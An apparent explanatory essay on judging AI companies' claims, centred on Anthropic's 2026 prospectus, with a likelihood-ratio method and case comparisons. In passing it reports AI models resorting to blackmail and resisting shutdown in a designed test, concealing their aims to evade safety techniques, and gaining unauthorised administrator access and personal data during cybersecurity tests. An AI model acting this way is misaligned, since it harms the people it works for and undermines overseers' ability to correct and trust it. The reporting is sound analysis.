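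## Anthropic's prospectus: one document for investors and officials

Anthropic filed a prospectus with the SEC on Form S-1 on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading less than four weeks later. Investors used the document to value the company. Officials and opponents could read it too, and a company might stay honest when each audience can see what it tells the other.

### What a prospectus must contain, and who is liable for it

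A prospectus must describe a company's business, finances and management, and the material risks of buying its shares. SEC staff review drafts and ask for changes, but they don't vouch for the final document. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

Buyers can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if they can show that the filing contained an untrue statement of material fact or misled them by omitting a material fact. Unlike investors who sue under Rule 10b-5, they don't have to prove that anyone lied or was reckless. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors, the executives who signed the filing and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

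An investor who paid Anthropic's offer price of $83 and sued when the shares stood at $50 could claim $33 a share, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic proved had another cause. The total can't exceed what the public paid. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Section 11 encourages companies to limit their boasts and include plenty of warnings. A company that overstates what its product can do, or leaves out a risk that later comes true, may owe its shareholders billions, while adding a warning takes only a few lines. Investors scared off by an exaggerated warning can't sue under section 11, because they never bought shares. Warnings also protect a company's forecasts under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, the only such protection available in an initial public offering.

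Shareholders may be able to sue a company for warning that something might happen when it already has, as the Ninth Circuit let them do with Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have had this rule in mind. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", so a list of risks can also contain admissions of fact.

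### What executives may say while selling shares

Before a company files publicly, it may sound out large institutional investors, but it may not offer its shares to the general public. The SEC can treat publicity that builds investors' interest as an offer, but the company may publish a limited notice of its plans. Anthropic (2026) published such a notice on June 1, announcing that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It did not state a price or the number of shares.

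Once the filing is public, executives can pitch the shares in meetings and in a *roadshow*, a series of presentations to investors. Buyers can sue over misleading statements in those pitches too, and most written sales material has to follow the rules for a prospectus. In 2004 Google added a Playboy interview with its founders to its prospectus because the magazine had published it during the offering. Companies usually stay cautious about what they say publicly for 25 days after trading begins, during which dealers must still supply the prospectus.

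AI developers can still give customers ordinary product information during a share offering, so Anthropic could put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale during its own. They can also speak more freely until 30 days before the filing if they don't mention the share sale. Most of September fell before that cut-off. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI might be only six to twelve months from being able to direct large numbers of agents to seize control of the internet, according to Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

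The rules may also explain why Anthropic said nothing about its cryptography findings while it was selling shares, since a public boast about an unreleased model might have counted as an illegal offer. Its silence is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears.

### The case that the models are valuable

Anthropic's best evidence that its models are valuable is what customers pay for them. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of the filing, gives revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. About 83% of its 2025 revenue came from usage-based charges, so customers could have cut back quickly if the models had disappointed them, but existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a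 year before.

Outsiders can use these figures to check Anthropic's April claim that its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months. Steady growth between those rates would have produced about $4.9 billion in first-quarter revenue, and the filing reports $4.7 billion. The April claim was roughly right, although Anthropic made it before it faced section 11 liability for the numbers.

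The first version of the filing left out the third quarter, which had ended 26 days earlier, and some critics accused Anthropic of hiding a slowdown. Revenue had grown by 45% in three months, after more than doubling in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, rejects the accusation because he thinks Anthropic couldn't have prepared full accounts to the required standard so quickly. He expects the third-quarter figures in a later amendment.

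Anthropic worded its grander claims as possibilities or opinions. For example, it "believes" that AI will transform the economy more than electricity or the internet did. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in such a filing isn't untrue just because it proves wrong, though the opinion can mislead if the company omits facts that undercut it.

### The same abilities as benefits and as risks

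Anthropic described several abilities as both valuable and dangerous. The table pairs passages that ABC News quotes with Mowshowitz's account of the company's strategy and a warning quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

| Ability | As a benefit | As a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and acting | Cognitive ability is now "producible at scale and accessible on demand" | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
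| Biology | AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach" | Anthropic's best models "have demonstrated" skills that could help people make biological weapons |
| AI research | Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models can improve themselves | Misaligned models "could undermine that work", including safety research |

Anthropic made its firmer claim about present ability in biology in the risk factors, where it said its models already have weapons-related skills. It said only that AI "could" bring cures. Larch did the reverse, keeping its impressive result for investors and its modest one for the safety report. Anthropic's claim about weapons-related skills also goes further than its earlier safety documents. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. The models had improved a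 good deal by October 2026, so the difference doesn't mean that Anthropic had understated the earlier model's abilities.

The third pair is the most uncomfortable for Anthropic because anyone who buys its shares is betting on a process that the company also lists as a danger. Mowshowitz identifies *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Ortutay quotes the company's warning that progress driven by AI could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

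Anthropic had published more precise figures on this process elsewhere. The newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes a paper that the Anthropic Institute released on June 4, three days after the notice of the draft filing. According to the paper, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and a typical engineer produced about eight times as much a day as in 2024. In the risk passage Nolan quotes, Anthropic describes Claude's part only as "a large and growing share".

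The newsletter describes the June paper as a case for pausing AI. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The two positions are compatible, but investors learned from the prospectus how little Anthropic was promising to do alone.

The prospectus was also vaguer about misbehaviour than a system card. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) says Anthropic disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. In one invented scenario in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the model tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of trials, even when told that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed that scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would attempt blackmail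 in ordinary use. The system card described these conditions, so readers could take them into account when interpreting the figure.

Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and the company warned investors that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". This warning makes the company's future safety claims less convincing, since a reassuring test result is weaker evidence if the model can hide what it is doing.

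### Whether to believe the warnings

The State of AI, a website, argues that the prospectus makes Anthropic's warnings more serious than its earlier ones, because a risk factor is a legal statement to people deciding whether to buy, whereas a company that sold itself on safety had risked little by talking about danger. Legal liability is a good reason to trust what Anthropic wrote about its revenue but a poor reason to trust its warnings, since companies are liable under section 11 for warnings they leave out and hardly ever for needless ones.

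Anthropic would also have found it hard to leave the risk of human extinction out of its prospectus. Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that one of the company's researchers had quit, saying that AI labs were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague had put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Omitting these fears would have strengthened the case of any shareholder who later sued over a disaster. If Anthropic's lawyers would have insisted on the warning whether or not the danger was real, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and reading it should barely change outsiders' views of the danger.

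The warning probably didn't frighten many buyers either. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) quotes Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, as saying he was "far less worried about AI ending humanity" than about security and operational failures. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its market value after a faulty software update.

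By that standard, Anthropic's less dramatic admissions are better evidence. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also said that insurers, perhaps even the whole industry together, might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent the break-ins, and they are the kind of failure Malek worries about. At least some of them were probably public already, so disclosing them may have done the company little harm.

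#### Whether the danger was advertising

A sceptic could see the warnings as a sales pitch. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that building AI means harnessing "cognition itself", and that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk and potential are, in some ways, the company's main selling point.

The prospectus was much tamer than the public statements of Anthropic's chief executive, which counts against the idea that the company wanted to impress buyers with danger. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". In 2025 he put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Nolan gives Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25% and treats it as the chance that AI destroys humanity, which is a narrower outcome. The key sentence in the prospectus gives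 no probability. It attributes "concerns" about existential risk to people inside the company, other researchers, regulators and policymakers, without saying whether Anthropic's leaders share them.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as routine and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He may expect too much of a document written by lawyers, but it does contrast with Amodei's essays, which suggests that Anthropic thought investors would prefer a fairly normal company. In the roadshow video, Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles" and said that Anthropic must manage the technology's risks carefully, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

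#### Comparison with other prospectuses

Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages by Ortutay's count (Nolan counts about 94). Those of SpaceX, which also develops frontier AI and went public in June 2026, fill 38 of more than 250 pages. Mills counts 69,800 words for Anthropic, 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, and 15,600 for Meta. Length is weak evidence of how dangerous a company's products are, since Quantinuum's section is also long and its products aren't generally expected to threaten humanity.

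SpaceX is a more useful comparison for judging the content of Anthropic's prospectus. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" and has said that it could destroy civilisation, so its lawyers faced much the same problem as Anthropic's. Yet Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in its risk factors. If Mills is right, SpaceX's lawyers felt able to write less, and legal caution can't fully explain what Anthropic wrote. But SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so AI was a smaller part of what its investors were buying.

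Officials can learn less than investors from either document. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI companies should have to write a second prospectus for the public. The SEC's rules cover what could hurt an investment, so Anthropic describes even a loss of control over AI largely in terms of regulation, reputation and harm to its business. A safety official would want to know how likely a loss of control is and who would get hurt.

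### What candour cost Anthropic

Investors showed no visible sign of being put off. When the roadshow began on November 10, Anthropic (2026) expected the 825 million shares on offer to be priced at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later it set the price at $83. Inquisitr reports that this valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it may still have to issue, up from $965 billion in its last private funding round in May. At $83, 825 million shares would bring in about $68 billion, so the reported total of $81.3 billion implies that Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold more shares than first planned.

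*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 and closed at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price, on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows. The price might have been higher without the warnings, but they clearly didn't prevent a successful sale.

In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company would not agree to allow all lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company and ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it. A divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full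 court to rehear the case.

Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere. This is good evidence that a developer's position on safety can harm it politically. It is weaker evidence that warning about AI's dangers can do so, because the dispute began when Anthropic refused to permit certain uses. Relations had not broken down completely, since Amodei took questions beside Trump at the White House on September 29.

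#### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, in the middle of the roadshow, four nonprofits including Public Citizen sued in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

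Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens largely with the companies' own warnings, about which the plaintiffs write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The plaintiffs quote Amodei's 25% estimate and a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". They also cite Anthropic's statement about insurance from an amended S-1 filed two days before the complaint.

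The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence. The executives' words may help show that the companies knew about the dangers, but they don't show that building such systems breaks any law. Private plaintiffs under this statute must also have lost money or property of their own.

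The nonprofits don't seem to have chosen whom to sue by how strongly each company had warned about AI. They also sued Meta, although the complaint quotes a milder warning from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He said superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including its misuse for cyberattacks or biological harm and whether humanity can keep control of it. A developer that gave milder warnings might still have been sued, though the plaintiffs would have had less to quote.

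If Anthropic had omitted the insurance warning from its prospectus and a disaster followed, shareholders could have sued over the omission. But by including it, Anthropic gave the nonprofits a statement, made under securities law, that the possible harm may be too large to insure. As of November 13, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims and no defendant had filed a response.

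## What the cases share, and how far to discount a claim

The companies in these cases tended to give investors and officials different facts about their models, or to give both the same account and expect both to like it. Their statements to the two groups rarely contradicted each other outright.

| Speaker | What investors or the public heard | What officials heard | What the speaker could gain | What later evidence showed |
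|---|---|---|---|---|
| European firms seeking tariffs | The same accounts that officials used | Lower profits in the years of alleged dumping | A higher tariff | Accounting choices lowered reported profits by about 1% of assets (a preliminary estimate) |
| Drug makers after an FDA rejection | 14% of the FDA's statements | Everything, since the FDA wrote the letters | A steadier share price | The letters contained far more, including higher death rates in seven cases |
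| Tesla, 2020–21 | Cars that drive themselves by the end of 2021 | Level 2 software and no firm date | A higher share price, and no need for a permit | Drivers still had to watch the road in November 2026 |
| Cruise, 2023 | The car stopped immediately | The full video for some agencies, accounts without the dragging for others | Permits and continued funding | The video showed the dragging, and Cruise accepted a criminal charge |
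| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated research intern and an "AGI era" | GPT-6 Astra was below High for self-improvement | Investment, but little from the rating itself | Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, and OpenAI rated the next Astra model High |
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview | Thousands of serious software flaws | The same | Publicity and officials' respect | Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found |
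| Anthropic and OpenAI on cryptography | Real weaknesses, with the methods withheld | Private warnings months earlier | Prestige and goodwill | American and British agencies confirmed the weaknesses, but not how much of the work AI did |
| Anthropic's prospectus | Enormous benefits and catastrophic risks | The same document | A record share sale and protection from lawsuits | Investors paid more than the planned price, and most of the claims remain open |

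Eight cases can't show how often companies mislead. Several are known only because somebody obtained a private record, and people look for records when they suspect something is wrong. A developer whose two accounts matched would seldom attract such attention.

### When the claims came

Tesla's December 2020 share sale fell between two of its letters to California's DMV, and buyers couldn't have read either one. Coincidences like this are easy to find, though this one looks bad. If a developer raises money four times a year, and a sceptic distrusts any announcement within 30 days before or after a funding round, the four windows cover about 240 days. Roughly two thirds of the developer's announcements would then look suspicious even if it chose their dates at random.

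A better test is whether a company's account changes when its incentives do. European manufacturers understated their profits while officials were deciding on a tariff, and preliminary evidence suggests they adjusted their reported profits upward five years later, when they wanted to show that the tariff was working. That reversal is hard to explain by chance. OpenAI's self-improvement ratings also changed, from below High in September to High for the next Astra model in November, but its incentives had not obviously changed in those eleven weeks, so the simplest explanation is that the newer model was better.

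The date of a modest claim also matters when the claim decides whether a rule applies. Tesla described its software as Level 2 while the DMV was deciding whether the company needed a permit. The description was probably accurate, but Tesla would have wanted to give it even if it were inaccurate.

Some disclosures came only after the news had begun to get out. Cruise made the dragging public on the day it lost its driverless permits. Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the source of the cryptography findings three days after the NSA announced them, although they had told the government months before. A late disclosure is poor evidence of candour, but its contents may still be fairly reliable, because a company that knows people are checking its story is less able to slant it.

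### How companies worded them

Tesla's statements about what its software could do at the time were mostly accurate, but its forecasts were off by years. Anthropic wrote more firmly in its prospectus about its models' weapons-related skills than about the cures they might bring. Whether a claim describes the present or predicts the future is therefore worth checking first, particularly since American law protects forecasts more than statements about the present.

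Companies can also choose between their best result and a typical one. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024) describes how OpenAI launched GPT-4o with a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI had let GPT-4o reason in steps, which usually raises scores, but compared it with models that had answered without reasoning in steps. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4.

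OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 could help people design biological weapons leaned instead toward understating the model's effect. The researchers divided the job into five parts. With the model's help, experts did better on all five and students on three. According to Chan, adding the parts together gives a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce. But OpenAI treated the parts as five separate experiments, applied a correction that made the standard for significance five times as strict, and reported no significant effect.

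Both choices were defensible, since statisticians do correct for multiple tests and OpenAI disclosed how it had tested GPT-4o. But one made a product look better and the other made a danger look smaller, as one would expect given the company's incentives. With only two examples, both picked by a critic, this pattern is suggestive at most.

In a newer case, from November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the models could design proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests had found evidence of binding to five targets. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the hit rate for GPT-6.2's designs as 35 of 322, or 10.9%. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported 19%. Specialised models had supplied the amino-acid sequences for OpenAI's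 designs and helped choose which to test.

In a computer-based evaluation, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's best model, which was internal and unreleased, met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, and its results matter most to a laboratory deciding whether to buy access. The internal model's results are more relevant to someone who wants to know what general models will soon be able to do, and for that reader OpenAI's headline isn't much of an exaggeration.

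Outsiders can check a claim that uses a defined term such as "Level 4", but not one that uses an undefined term such as "AGI era". Ordinary words such as "most" can matter just as much. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 computing operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, backslashN (2026) worried that this was very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Another commenter replied that, because Kaplan wrote "most", the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. California's safety law uses the same figure to define the models it covers, so officials have reason to ask which models were the exceptions.

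### Lies, disagreements and different questions

Two statements that seem to conflict may be about different things. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. This is compatible with Kaplan's claim that most of its models were cheap to train, because he counted only the training of each model, and Anthropic also needs computing power to serve customers and run experiments. Larch's 76% and 22% are compatible for the same reason, as are OpenAI's intern claim and its below-High rating.

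Staff may also honestly disagree. CJ Moore, the Tesla engineer, apparently didn't share Elon Musk's view of when the cars would drive themselves. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether their companies can safely release their strongest models. When insiders with access to the same data reach different conclusions, outsiders should be less certain too, whichever insider speaks for the company.

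To show deception, an outsider needs evidence of what the speaker knew at the time. Cruise's leaders already knew about the dragging when they let staff keep telling reporters that the car had stopped. Prosecutors allege that Nate's founder knew the app completed almost no purchases automatically. Such evidence should lower confidence in everything else the speaker says, but a disagreement or a mismatch between two tests should not.

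Some critics ask only whether a claim has support, whatever the motive behind it. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as claims about performance or capability without empirical or rigorous theoretical backing. The definition covers both the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on an image-recognition benchmark, and a researcher whose medical images came from a single hospital and who didn't realise that the results wouldn't carry over to other hospitals.

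But an unsupported claim can be true. Thais called the expectation that AGI will arrive soon perhaps the most common belief about AI that lacks a scientific basis, and thought that claims about language models' reasoning were largely ungrounded. Todd notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. That progress would have badly surprised anyone who had assumed that unsupported claims about AI were false.

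### How far a statement should move the listener

Outsiders can use the likelihood ratio to discount a claim without dismissing it. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a new model can break into well-defended networks. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance the company would tell investors the model can do this if it can, and a 50% chance the company would say so if it can't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Multiplying the initial odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43, by 1.8 gives odds of 0.77, so the claim raises the probability from 30% to 44%.

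The table applies the same calculation to other statements. All the inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real developer.

| Statement | Probability if the model has the capability | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Listener moves from 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boast to investors | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 44% |
| Admission in a safety report | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 81% |
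| Denial in the same report | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 18% |
| Admission when danger also sells | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 42% |

The admission is persuasive because a company whose model lacked the dangerous capability would hardly ever make it. The denial is much weaker evidence, since in this example a company whose model has the capability denies it half the time, perhaps because its staff didn't test hard enough to find it. A regulator could therefore reasonably act on a developer's admission but ask for proof of a denial.

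The admission's value depends almost entirely on the 0.05 probability that it is made falsely. If customers or investors admire a frightening model, a company might claim a danger that doesn't exist. Once the probability of a false admission rises to 0.3, the admission is no more persuasive than the boast. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra both had this problem before outsiders had tested either model. OpenAI's precautionary rating in biology is closer to the 0.05 case, because that danger attracts few customers.

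If a company would make a boast equally often whether or not it were true, the boast has a ratio of 1, and the listener should stay at 30%. Obvious marketing isn't a reason to go below 30%, although people who are tired of hype often react as if it were.

A company's silence about a capability can be more informative than a boast. If a company would boast 90% of the time when it had the capability and half the time when it didn't, silence lowers the probability that it has the capability from an initial estimate of 30% to 8%. This inference works only if the company had no other reason to keep quiet. Anthropic had legal reasons to keep quiet about an unreleased model while it was selling shares, and a developer may also hide a success from its competitors.

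Repeating a claim adds little evidence. Someone who heard the same boast in a pitch, a blog post and an interview, and counted each as separate evidence, would raise their confidence in it from 30% to 71%. If all three rest on one internal test, their confidence should rise only to 44%, the same as after hearing it once. Even an admission and a boast from the same company aren't independent, because a faulty test could have produced both.

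The starting probability matters as much as the discount. Someone who already thought the capability 70% likely would reach 81% after the investor boast. Someone who started at 30% would need the admission to reach about the same level. Much of the disagreement about whether to believe AI companies probably comes from different starting probabilities.

### Five checks

The following questions run roughly from the easiest to answer to the hardest:

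1. **Who benefits if people believe the claim?** This determines how often the company would make it if it were false. The answer can differ for the same sentence, since a dangerous skill may attract one audience and alarm another.
2. **What did the company tell other people?** Filings, system cards, court papers and customer pages are the places to look. A difference between them may be innocent, but it usually reveals which tests or conditions the original claim left out.
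3. **Does the important term have a definition?** If no result could prove the claim wrong, there isn't much to believe or disbelieve.
4. **How hard did anyone test the model?** Weak tests matter most when the company is reporting that a model can't do something. For an impressive result, the number of attempts and the tools are more important.
5. **Who confirmed the result, and what could they see?** This is the most valuable check when it is available.

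Chan gave similar advice in 2024, arguing that headline claims often mislead but specific claims about benchmark results are "almost always correct", so readers should look at which tests, rival models and methods a company chose. Chan also recommended ignoring small differences in scores and trying the model on one's own tasks. Trying the model is the best of these suggestions for a customer, but customers can't try models that stay inside the company, which have become much more important since 2024.

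Outside testing confirms less when the testers had poor access to the model. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post about that model's safety testing, inferred that Britain's AI Security Institute had received only shallow access, because Anthropic would probably have mentioned anything deeper. Users with more time and better techniques might later find dangerous skills that testers with shallow access had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off, which matters because finding no dangerous skills confirms rather little when testers had to work around a model's refusals.

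### Applying the checks to a claim about research speed

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). A doubling of research speed appears to trigger the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In November METR published two reviews of the subject, so outsiders can now judge the statement better than most such statements.

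Anthropic had something to gain from staying below its own threshold, so a modest figure deserves some suspicion. But it also had some incentive to report a higher one. The company was about to sell shares to investors who might have welcomed faster research, and in September Dario Amodei publicly named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern.

The second check is the most revealing. Brinsa compares the public report with a private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more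 informative than "less than two".

"A factor of 2" can refer to several different measurements. METR's main estimate is of how fast Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) shortened this to say that Anthropic was developing AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which drops the restriction to well-specified tasks. Anthropic's sentence was about how much AI speeds up the research, which isn't quite the same as either.

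The measurements are also rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

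METR suggests that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', or because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration came from undermeasuring the older models. Weak testing can therefore make a company's models look less capable at first and its later progress look faster.

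METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would put the speed-up due to AI at about 1.7 (80% of the way from 1 to 1.9). This is a crude way to divide the credit, but it fits Anthropic's wording, which referred to the speed-up due to AI and not the total.

METR had unusually good access for an outside reviewer, but limited independence. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR needs companies' cooperation for this kind of access, so its willingness to publish a disagreement makes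 the review more believable.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate reason. It let METR publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

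The best reading of Anthropic's sentence is that the speed-up was close to two and might have been more. The public report doesn't look like a lie, because the private estimate was below two and Anthropic gave the less certain version to an evaluator that was free to publish its own verdict. But the public version played down the uncertainty, which mattered to anyone who wanted to know whether the company had crossed its threshold.

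Anthropic may have accepted that its own figures needed outside checks. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. Anthropic gave a first set of its own numbers and planned to embed evaluators from several organisations to verify them.

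### How earlier claims turned out

If AI companies' claims usually come true, discounting them heavily will mislead people. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the public had both expected far too little progress. AI researchers came closer but also underestimated it. A listener would have done well to assume that what leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

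Outsiders' forecasts, including Todd's, were far too low. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected less. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed that figure by July.

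The errors were largest in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. Todd counts the first such problem as solved in September 2026. Most of the panel's forecasts were for far less progress than AI lab leaders had been warning about.

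These results are a strong argument for raising the starting probability in the earlier calculation. Company leaders have an interest in optimism, but they also see models months before anyone else does, and over this period that early access seems to have helped their accuracy more than their bias hurt it. Their record may look better than it should, though, because progress was speeding up, which makes anyone who leans towards optimism look right.

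Outsiders have also overestimated progress at times. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. The best score was 72% when they made their predictions. Many expected it to approach 90% by the end of the year, but it ended closer to 80%. Some had reasoned that developers were working especially hard on the test because they liked to feature it in announcements.

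*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, is much harsher than Todd's assessment. Of the five prominent predictions the site had settled by August 2026, only one had come true. The misses included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The correct prediction was researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

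Five predictions are too few to support a percentage, especially since the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. It also marks each as a hit or a miss, so a forecast that comes true a few months late counts the same as one that never does. In Amodei's case, for example, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its own codebase. Amodei was wrong about the date, and other companies may well be further behind, but someone who had dismissed his forecast as sales talk would have been further from the truth than he was. Todd's approach suits this question better because it measures the delay.

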